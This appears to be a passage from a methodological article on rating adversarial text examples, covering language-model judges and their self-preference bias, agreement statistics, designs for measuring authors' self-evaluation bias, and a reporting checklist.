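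When Tang and Qu combined the last two columns into one score, no model did better than a single person by a clear margin. The estimates are rough because there were only 19 bad pairs, and the difference between the best model and three people could be due to chance. But results were similar on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers. The best model result there matched one person but not three.

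Adversarial text usually contains a larger share of bad examples than other text, which makes it easier to notice when a judge approves every label. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, such a judge would have agreed with readers only about 72% of the time. The problem would be harder to notice after a good filter has removed bad examples, because most of the remaining ones keep their label.

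Adding more models doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check whether labels were valid. The models unanimously approved about 58% of the valid labels but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones, and 26% of the invalid labels were missed by every model.

### Calibrating the judge on human ratings

Calibration here means checking the judge against people on a sample of the study's own texts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalizes this check. With three human raters, the test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person each match the other two. The model may do slightly worse than the person, because it is cheaper. It passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the people.

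*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied this test to Gemini 3 Flash as a judge comparing descriptions of a neural network's parts. Three graduate students rated 50 items in random order without knowing which method had produced each description. Gemini scored 0.897 for agreement with the other raters, the students scored 0.885, and Gemini passed against all three. The test's allowance was 0.15, so Gemini could have scored noticeably lower than the students and still passed.

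*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses a simpler check. It replaces one human rater at a time with the model and recalculates alpha. If alpha barely changes, the model is about as consistent with the group as the person it replaced.

Both checks measure overall agreement, so a judge that rarely rejects a text can pass when most texts are good. Researchers should also report how often the judge rejects texts that people rejected. If people reject only 5% of texts, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten rejected texts, too few for a useful estimate. Adding texts with known faults, such as the "good sign" example, helps, but those faults may be easier to catch than the ones the attack usually produces.

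### Self-preference

Self-preference bias, the machine counterpart of self-evaluation bias, is a language model's tendency to rate its own text higher than equally good text from other sources. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested it by having models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. The models tended to favour their own. Models that the researchers trained to better recognise their own writing also favoured it more strongly.

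A model that favours its own text isn't necessarily biased, because its text may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model could be right to choose its own text over a much weaker model's every time. To separate bias from quality, researchers need another measure of quality, known as a gold judgment.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks whose answers can be checked directly and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference was for answers that were better. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced its preference for its own answers when they were not better.

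*Breaking the Mirror* calls a choice illegitimate self-preference if the judge picks its own summary but the gold judges prefer the other one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures bias by subtracting the gold score from the score that the judge gives its own text, so a 4.5 from the judge and a gold score of 4.0 give a bias of 0.5.

Plausibility has no answer key, so the gold judgments have to come from people. Using other language models instead can hide a bias that all the models share. These invented average ratings show how:

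| Text | Judge A | Judge B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by model A | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Written by model B | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Written by people | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Judge A rates its own text 0.4 points higher than model B's, but this isn't self-preference, because judge B and the human raters also score model A's text 0.4 points higher. Both judges favour model-written text over human text. They rate model A's text 0.9 points higher than the human text, while people rate the two equally. Judge A scores every kind of text just 0.1 points higher than judge B does, so it would seem almost unbiased if judge B supplied the gold scores.

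*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports "AI-AI bias", the tendency of models to favour text written by other models, but finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If the same holds for adversarial text, using a judge from another developer would not remove this bias from a comparison of human-written and model-written attacks.

Models may share a taste because they favour predictable text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated predictable text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. This preference could also lead a model judge to underrate unusual but natural phrases written by people.

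### When a text fools both the target and the judge

If the judge has the same weakness as the target, it may also mislabel a valid adversarial example, and the example will then be wrongly rated as having a changed correct label. If the judge and the target were the same model answering the same question, the judge would reject every successful example, because success means the model gave the text a different label.

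*LBA* illustrates the problem because it used GPT-4o as a judge in one experiment and as a target in another. When the attack altered film-review sentences to fool GPT-4o, the model mislabeled 71.7% of them. GPT-4o also judged film-review sentences altered to fool BERT, and it gave 66.2% of those their original label. That percentage doesn't show how many of the remaining sentences really changed sentiment and how many fooled GPT-4o as well as BERT.

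*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) measured how often errors carry over from one model to another. The researchers gave altered texts that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers to Llama Guard 2, a language model that screens content. On one dataset, Llama Guard misclassified 8% to 15% of the altered texts whose originals it had classified correctly, and 31% to 42% of the toxic ones. The alterations may have changed the correct label of some of these texts, so measuring the true rate of shared errors would require human labels.

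Shared errors can distort the ranking of attacks. Suppose two attacks each produce 100 successful examples, and people find that 70 from each keep their label. The judge correctly rejects the other 30 from each, but it also wrongly rejects 30% of the first attack's valid texts and 10% of the second's. It therefore accepts 49 examples from the first attack and 63 from the second. The first attack looks worse because it fools a second model, the judge, more often, although both attacks preserve the label equally well.

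Tang and Qu found that a model's mistaken flags tend to fall on texts that are hard for other models. They tested ten smaller language models on the English and French pairs whose labels people supported. The models were 18.9 points less accurate on the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the others. A similar analysis of pairs flagged by one person gave a gap of 13.7 points, so ordinary difficulty does not fully explain the overlap between models.

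In one French pair about an artist's materials, 92% of native speakers chose the sentence with "matériaux" over the one with "médiums". All the model raters flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models favoured the sentence that most speakers chose. Removing the flagged French pairs would have deleted 426 pairs, including 341 whose labels people supported.

A repeat of the test in Dutch found a gap of 13.4 points for Gemini's ratings, but did not clearly show that model flags marked harder pairs than human flags did. The results concern natural differences in difficulty, not texts built to fool a model. An attack is designed to find a model's errors, so the overlap could be larger.

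For grammar and plausibility, shared weaknesses can raise scores instead of lowering them. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, altered English texts so that translation software would handle them badly. One version of their method then replaced more words to lower the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model calculates the words to be. Thirteen people rated the results from 1 to 5:

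| Text | Perplexity | Grammar, rated by people | Plausibility, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Altered by whole words only | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Altered, then adjusted for low perplexity | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The adjusted texts were as fluent as the originals by perplexity, but people found them the worst of the three. In one, a pump is "covered by a lifetime manufacturer joist". The perplexity scores came from the same model that guided the adjustments, so they mainly confirm that the search worked, as does TFAdjusted's 0% error rate. A judge answering written questions might have detected the problem, unless the attack had also used that judge to select its texts.

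### Choosing a judge and checking it with people

The judge should come from a different model family than the target and any model that wrote or filtered the texts. This avoids the worst case, but it doesn't make the judge independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer and between more accurate models. By contrast, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Three judges that agree therefore provide less evidence than three independent raters would.

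As in a human rating study, researchers should hide the sources of the texts from the judge and mix in unaltered originals. In *LBA*, for example, GPT-4o called only 38% of the attack's film-review sentences "fully understood", but the published comparison doesn't include the percentage for the unaltered sentences, so it isn't clear how much the attack lowered it.

People should then rate a random sample from every method without seeing the judge's scores. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) took 30 rewritten claims for each of 23 persuasion techniques and had a person check whether the original label still applied. The researchers dropped the eight techniques that kept the label 80% of the time or less, which an overall average would not have identified. The remaining 15 kept it 90.2% of the time.

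Researchers should also have people check the texts on which two judges disagree and those that a judge rejects. Tang and Qu recommend having people check flagged items rather than deleting them, since many are valid and especially hard for models. People also need to check some texts that every judge accepted, because checking only disagreements would miss errors that the judges share.

The human sample can also correct the judge's overall result. Suppose the judge accepts 1,600 of 2,000 texts and rejects 400, and people check 100 chosen at random from each group. They approve 90 of the accepted texts and 40 of the rejected ones. The estimated number of good texts is 1,440 plus 160, or 80% of the total. With three raters per text, this would take 600 ratings and cost $120 to $150 at You and Lowd's prices. To compare methods, researchers would need a separate sample and correction for each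 method, because the judge may treat human-written and model-written texts differently.

### What a model cannot rate from the text

Like any other outside rater, a language model can't rate effort or helpfulness from the finished example. "Pabst cheap beer" might have been its author's first attempt or fortieth, and the phrase doesn't show whether coloured words helped the author find it. Guessing the effort from the number of changed words would be unreliable, because a one-word change can take an hour to find.

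If a language model carries out the attack, researchers can record its queries, running time and cost. They could also ask it how difficult the task was, but they would have no reason to treat its answer as equivalent to a person's rating of effort.

Suspicion is a partial exception. A model can predict whether a text will seem altered, but researchers can test the prediction only by asking the kind of people the text is meant to convince.

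## Analysing the ratings and measuring self-evaluation bias

Once authors and independent raters have scored the same texts, a researcher can estimate how much authorship raised the scores. The first step is to measure how well the independent raters agree, because noise in the ratings can hide a bias or be mistaken for one.

### How agreement statistics work

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two people's scores for the same text. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever texts they belong to.

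alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

If people differ as much on one text as they do across all texts, alpha is 0. In these invented results, two people rate four texts of mixed quality and then four good ones:

| | Mixed texts | Good texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of scores | 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 4 and 4, 5 and 4 | 4 and 4, 5 and 4, 4 and 5, 4 and 4 |
| Exact matches | 25% | 50% |
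| Observed disagreement | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Expected disagreement | 3.39 | 0.43 |
| Alpha | 0.78 | -0.17 |

The raters agreed more often on the good texts, yet alpha fell below zero. Ratings of the good texts vary so little that a one-point difference is as large as any in the data. A filter that removes bad adversarial examples can lower alpha in the same way, even if the raters are just as careful.

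In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they labelled how research papers describe their human raters. For some questions, nearly every paper got the same label, so percentage agreement was high but alpha was low, and in one case negative. Researchers should therefore publish percentage agreement and the spread of scores along with alpha.

Squared differences treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Alpha also has an ordinal version, which suits a 1-to-5 scale better. It measures the distance between two scores by how many of the ratings fall between them.

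The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. Suppose differences between texts contribute a variance of 0.3, differences in raters' strictness 0.2, and everything else 0.5. The correlation for a single rating is then 0.3 ÷ 1.0, or 0.30. A second version leaves strictness out of the total and gives 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. The second version is appropriate when every rater scores every text, because a strict rater then lowers all the scores equally. If different people rate different texts, strictness adds to the error, so the first version is appropriate.

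### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement may come from unclear instructions or from real differences in taste. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement statistics don't distinguish the two. Researchers can investigate by having each person rate a few texts again later in the session. If people repeat their own scores but differ from one another, they probably have stable but different standards. If they don't repeat their own scores, they may be guessing, tired or unsure what the question means. People may also repeat a score because they remember it, so the two ratings of each text should be far apart.

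If raters disagree because they read a question in different ways, as they may with the combined grammar score, the researcher should split or reword the question. If they understand the question but disagree about whether "Pabst cheap beer" sounds natural, that disagreement is part of the result.

### How many raters a study needs

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k raters will be if a single rater has reliability r:

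reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, the averages of three raters would have a correlation of about 0.56 (0.9 ÷ 1.6) with the averages of another three raters from the same population.

| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, so a high figure doesn't rule out mistakes that most of them share.

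You and Lowd chose three raters per text to reduce variance. If one rater's reliability is 0.3, three raters are too few to choose the best individual examples with much confidence. They are more than the study needs to compare methods, because a method's average also becomes more precise as the number of texts grows.

For example, 1,500 ratings split evenly over four methods leave 375 per method. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.3, the standard error of a method's average is 0.05 with 375 texts given one rating each, 0.07 with 125 texts given three ratings each, and 0.10 with about 37 texts given ten ratings each. More texts are therefore better than more raters per text for estimating a method's average, as long as each rater sees an equal share of every method's texts.

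Dyrmishi and colleagues came close to the first of these designs. The first part of their questionnaire collected about 1,650 ratings of texts drawn from a pool of roughly 1,600 altered texts. This is efficient for comparing nine attacks, but so little overlap between raters makes agreement hard to calculate. They report no agreement statistic. A good compromise is to get one rating for most texts and several for a random subset.

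### A worked estimate of the bias

The following averages are invented. Participants rate the plausibility of automatic texts, which an attack program wrote, and of texts they made themselves with the program's help. Crowd workers then rate the same texts without knowing where they came from.

| Rater | Automatic texts | Tool-assisted texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2.6 | 4.1 (their own) | 1.5 |
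| Blind peers | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Participants minus peers | -0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Human help improves plausibility by 1.5 points according to the participants' ratings and by 0.8 points according to the peers' ratings. The 0.7-point difference is the estimate of self-evaluation bias.

The estimated self-evaluation bias is about 0.7. Participants gave their own tool-assisted texts 4.1, which is 0.6 higher than the 3.5 that peers gave them. But participants rated the automatic texts 0.1 lower than peers did, which suggests that they are slightly stricter. If they had not written the tool-assisted texts, they would probably have given them about 3.4.

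This calculation assumes that the two groups differ in strictness by the same amount for both kinds of text. If participants are 0.1 stricter on automatic texts, it assumes they would also be 0.1 stricter on other people's tool-assisted texts. The data can't confirm this, because participants never rated anyone else's tool-assisted texts.

### How the assumption can fail

Two groups can differ more on one kind of text than on another even when authorship has nothing to do with it. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report what happened when researchers repeated earlier rating studies with new people. In one study, five people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. Another team later repeated the task with five new raters:

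| Source of the text | Original raters | New raters | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference questions and answers | 4.95 | 4.38 | 0.57 |
| The system under study | 4.71 | 3.85 | 0.86 |
| An older system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 0.94 |

The new raters were stricter throughout, but by different amounts. The gap between the reference texts and the older system was 0.87 for the first group and 1.24 for the second. If the first group had been peers and the second had been authors rating their own work, the calculation above would have attributed the 0.37-point difference to authorship.

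Some of this may be a ceiling effect. The first group's average of 4.95 was almost at the top of the scale, so those raters could hardly have scored the reference texts higher. Authors who give themselves many 5s will cause the same problem.

Which group is stricter can also depend on the question. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, native speakers gave altered texts lower scores than professional speakers for clarity (2.55 versus 2.63) but higher scores for preserving the meaning (2.15 versus 2.00). The differences are small, but they are a reason not to use a group's strictness on one question to correct its ratings on another.

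In You and Lowd's plan, participants also rate the automatic texts, and unlike the crowd workers, they know that a program produced them. If knowing this lowers their scores for those texts, the 0.7 includes prejudice against programs as well as favour towards their own work. Mixing the automatic texts in with the others, unlabelled, would reduce this problem, though participants may still recognise a phrase like "disconsolate Ribbon beer" as a program's work.

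### Having authors rate one another's texts

In a better design, participants also rate each other's texts, without seeing names or methods. Researchers can then compare how the same population rates its own work and other people's. Suppose that participants in the invented study give other people's tool-assisted texts an average of 3.9 and still give automatic texts 2.6.

Participants rated their own texts 4.1 and other people's 3.9, so the estimated authorship bias is 0.2. The other 0.5 of the original 0.7 arises because participants rate tool-assisted texts higher than crowd workers do, whoever wrote them. Participants may be impressed by a clever substitution because they know how hard it is to find one. If they had rated other people's texts 3.2, the estimated bias would have been 0.9, and the first estimate of 0.7 would have been too low.

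The crowd workers' ratings are still useful. Participants see a 1.3-point improvement from human help even in other people's work, while crowd workers see a 0.8-point improvement. If the texts have to convince ordinary readers, 0.8 is the better estimate of how much the help improves them.

You and Lowd's plan already has three participants attack each original independently, so each could rate their own version and the other two. All three know the original, which removes a common difference between authors and outside raters, who often haven't seen it. But participants may judge the other versions against their own. Researchers could test for this by also having them rate texts based on originals they haven't seen.

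If each participant rated 15 of their own texts this way, they would have to rate 30 texts by others. At the pace You and Lowd expect of crowd workers, this would take up to 54 minutes. Participants should be told that these ratings won't affect anyone's bonus, because otherwise they may mark down their rivals. They will recognise their own texts, but this isn't a problem, because recognition is part of what produces the bias being measured.

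### The social relations model

Psychologists use a similar design to study self-enhancement. Members of a group rate one another and themselves, for example on how friendly they are. The social relations model, which David Kenny and his colleagues developed, divides each rating into the group's average, the rater's leniency, the standing of the person they are rating, and something specific to that pair. In 2004, Virginia Kwan, Kenny and others proposed measuring self-enhancement as what remains of a self-rating after removing the first three. For adversarial text, this becomes:

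bias = self-rating − group average − author's leniency − quality of the author's texts

Suppose a participant rates her own texts 4.5, and the group's average rating for other people's texts is 3.9. She rates other people's texts 4.3, so her leniency is 4.3 − 3.9 = 0.4. The others rate her texts 3.6, so the quality of her texts is 3.6 − 3.9 = −0.3. Her expected self-rating is 3.9 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 4.0, so her bias is 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5.

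Simpler comparisons would give misleading answers for her. She rates her own texts only 0.2 higher than other people's, which makes her look nearly unbiased, but the comparison ignores that her texts are worse than average. She also rates them 0.9 higher than other people do, but part of that is her general leniency. (The full model makes a small correction because nobody's average includes a blind rating of their own work.)

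If everyone rates a balanced share of the others' texts, differences in leniency and quality average out to zero over the whole group. The average bias is then the average rating people give their own texts minus the average they give others' texts, which is 0.2 in the example. The full calculation is necessary only for studying individual authors, for example to test whether experts are less biased than novices. It needs many ratings per person, because the noise in all three averages carries over into the estimate.

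### Models for ordered and repeated ratings

A rating of 4 is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good, and moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than moving from 2 to 3. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of problems in evaluating generated text, cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers treated ordered ratings as evenly spaced numbers. It also cites work by Howcroft and Rieser showing that treating them this way makes real differences harder to detect.

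An ordinal model instead assumes that each text has an underlying quality on a continuous scale, and that raters use cut-offs to turn it into a score from 1 to 5. This helps with the ceiling effect. For example, with evenly spaced cut-offs, a slightly more lenient rater might raise a middling text's average from 3.00 to 3.48 but a good text's only from 4.36 to 4.68. The model correctly treats the leniency as equal in both cases, whereas the averages make the rater look more generous to the middling text.

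Ratings also come in groups. One person gives many ratings, one author writes many texts, and several texts come from the same original. A mixed-effects model adds an adjustment for each rater, author and original, so that it doesn't treat 50 ratings from one strict person as 50 independent pieces of evidence. For the design with cross-ratings, the model could be:

log-odds of a score above a given cut-off = tool help + participant + (tool help × participant) + own text + adjustments for rater, author, original and text − cut-off

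"Participant" is the general difference in strictness between participants and crowd workers. The term in brackets lets that difference vary with the kind of text. "Own text" is the self-evaluation bias. A value of 0.5 would mean that authorship multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.65. Without cross-ratings, the bracketed term and "own text" apply to the same ratings, so no software can separate their effects.

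*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) used ordinal models to compare how experts and language models scored three kinds of AI counsellor in simulated counselling. On all five measures, the difference between the experts' and the language models' scores depended on which counsellor they were scoring. People and language models may differ more than two groups of people would, but here too it would have been wrong to assume that both groups of raters were equally strict.

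Ignoring repeated ratings can make weak evidence look strong. Dyrmishi and colleagues used tests that treat every answer as independent, although each person in the first part judged five altered texts. On that assumption, the gap in suspicion between professional and native speakers (64.6% versus 57.0%) is about 3 standard errors. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8, and the gap shrinks to a little over 2 standard errors, which would not be significant at the 1% level used in the study. The 0.2 is a guess, but anyone could calculate the real figure from the published individual answers. The much larger difference between altered and unaltered texts would still be significant after this correction.

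The precision of an estimate of self-evaluation bias depends mostly on the number of authors. If the average bias is 0.7 and the estimates for individual authors have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 0.5 to 0.9 with 54 authors and about 0.1 to 1.3 with ten. The statistical model should also let the bias differ between authors, or the interval will be too narrow.

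Researchers can choose the sample size by simulation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes a method that simulates 200 experiments from assumed effects and variances, then counts how many detect the effect. The method treats ratings as normally distributed, which the paper calls an imperfect assumption. Researchers could instead generate scores from an ordinal model.

A complicated model may not produce stable estimates when there are few authors or hardly any low scores. As a simple check, the researcher can calculate one bias estimate per author and test whether the average estimate differs from zero. If the result conflicts with the model's, the researcher should look for the reason before relying on either.

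### Rating only the successful attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues drew their altered texts from 25,283 successful attacks. This makes sense for finding out what readers think of texts that get past a model, but it can distort a comparison of methods, because different methods succeed on different originals. Suppose people attack 100 reviews, half of them easy, with these invented plausibility scores:

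| Method | Easy reviews | Hard reviews | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.0 | no successes | 4.0 |
| Select | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Select has a lower average rating even though it produced better texts on the easy reviews and was the only method that worked on the hard ones. Comparing the methods only on reviews where both succeeded would correctly favour Select, but it would leave out the hard reviews. Researchers should also report the percentage of all attempts that produced usable texts, which can't exceed 50% for Manual here, however good its successful texts are.

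Authors may also overrate their successful attacks more than their failed ones, as the IKEA effect suggests. A bias estimate from successes alone would then not apply to all their work. Researchers could test this by sending a sample of failed attacks to the same raters and comparing the authors' bias on failed and successful attacks.

### What to report

Researchers often leave out the details that readers need to check a rating study. Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated longer generated texts, and looked for 20 basic pieces of information. More than half the papers gave seven or fewer. Only 9% reported statistics such as significance tests or confidence intervals, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. About half the papers with more than one rater reported how much the raters agreed. Of the papers that described their raters, 13% used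 their own authors as raters.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract similar information about 2,667 rating and labelling tasks. Only 18.7% of the descriptions mentioned rater training, and 24.0% mentioned the raters' language proficiency. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. The extraction was imperfect, but it matched the team's agreed labels about as well as the members' own labels had matched one another.

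Even a full description can contain mistakes. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in every experiment selected for repetition, such as loading the wrong texts for people to rate. Published numbers sometimes didn't match the data. Dyrmishi and colleagues give a test statistic of −412 for the difference in clarity between altered and unaltered texts, but with fewer than 4,000 ratings its magnitude could not have exceeded about 60. The agreement figures in Mei and colleagues' model paragraph for reporting a study like theirs differ from those in their methods section. Neither error changes the main findings, but generating the published figures directly from the data would have prevented both.

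The repeat studies show why a report should include the number of raters and the form of the question. In one, six people rated from 0 to 100 how well systems preserved a sentence's meaning. The system that came first in the original study came last in the repeat, and only 6 of the 15 pairwise rankings stayed the same. In another study, people chose which of two texts was closer in meaning to the original, and two repeats with 120 raters each preserved all six rankings. Belz and colleagues found that studies with more raters and fewer answer options tended to repeat better, though these studies also differed in other ways.

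Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, provide a detailed form for describing a human evaluation. They recommend completing it before the study starts and publishing it as part of a preregistration, a public record of the plan. Thomson and colleagues also recommend more pilot testing. The checklist below combines this guidance with points specific to authors who rate their own texts:

| Topic | What to report |
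|---|---|
| Plan | Hypotheses, how the researchers chose the sample size, and any later changes |
| Texts | Numbers attempted, successful and rated for each method, and how the researchers selected them |
| Raters | Number, recruitment, language, training and pay, and whether any researchers were among them |
| Authorship | Which raters scored their own texts, others' texts or both, and who knew the originals |
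| Questions | Exact wording, scale and instructions, and whether raters knew the method |
| Workload | Ratings per text and texts per rater |
| Exclusions | Rules for removing raters or answers, and how many the researchers removed |
| Agreement | The statistic and its version for each question, with percentage agreement |
| Scores | The full spread from 1 to 5 for each method, separately for authors and peers |
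| Bias | The calculation, its confidence interval and the assumption about strictness |
| Model | All the terms, and how it handles repeated raters, authors and originals |
| Language-model judges | Exact version, prompt and settings, and the results of checks against people |
| Data | Individual ratings without names, and the code that produced the published figures |
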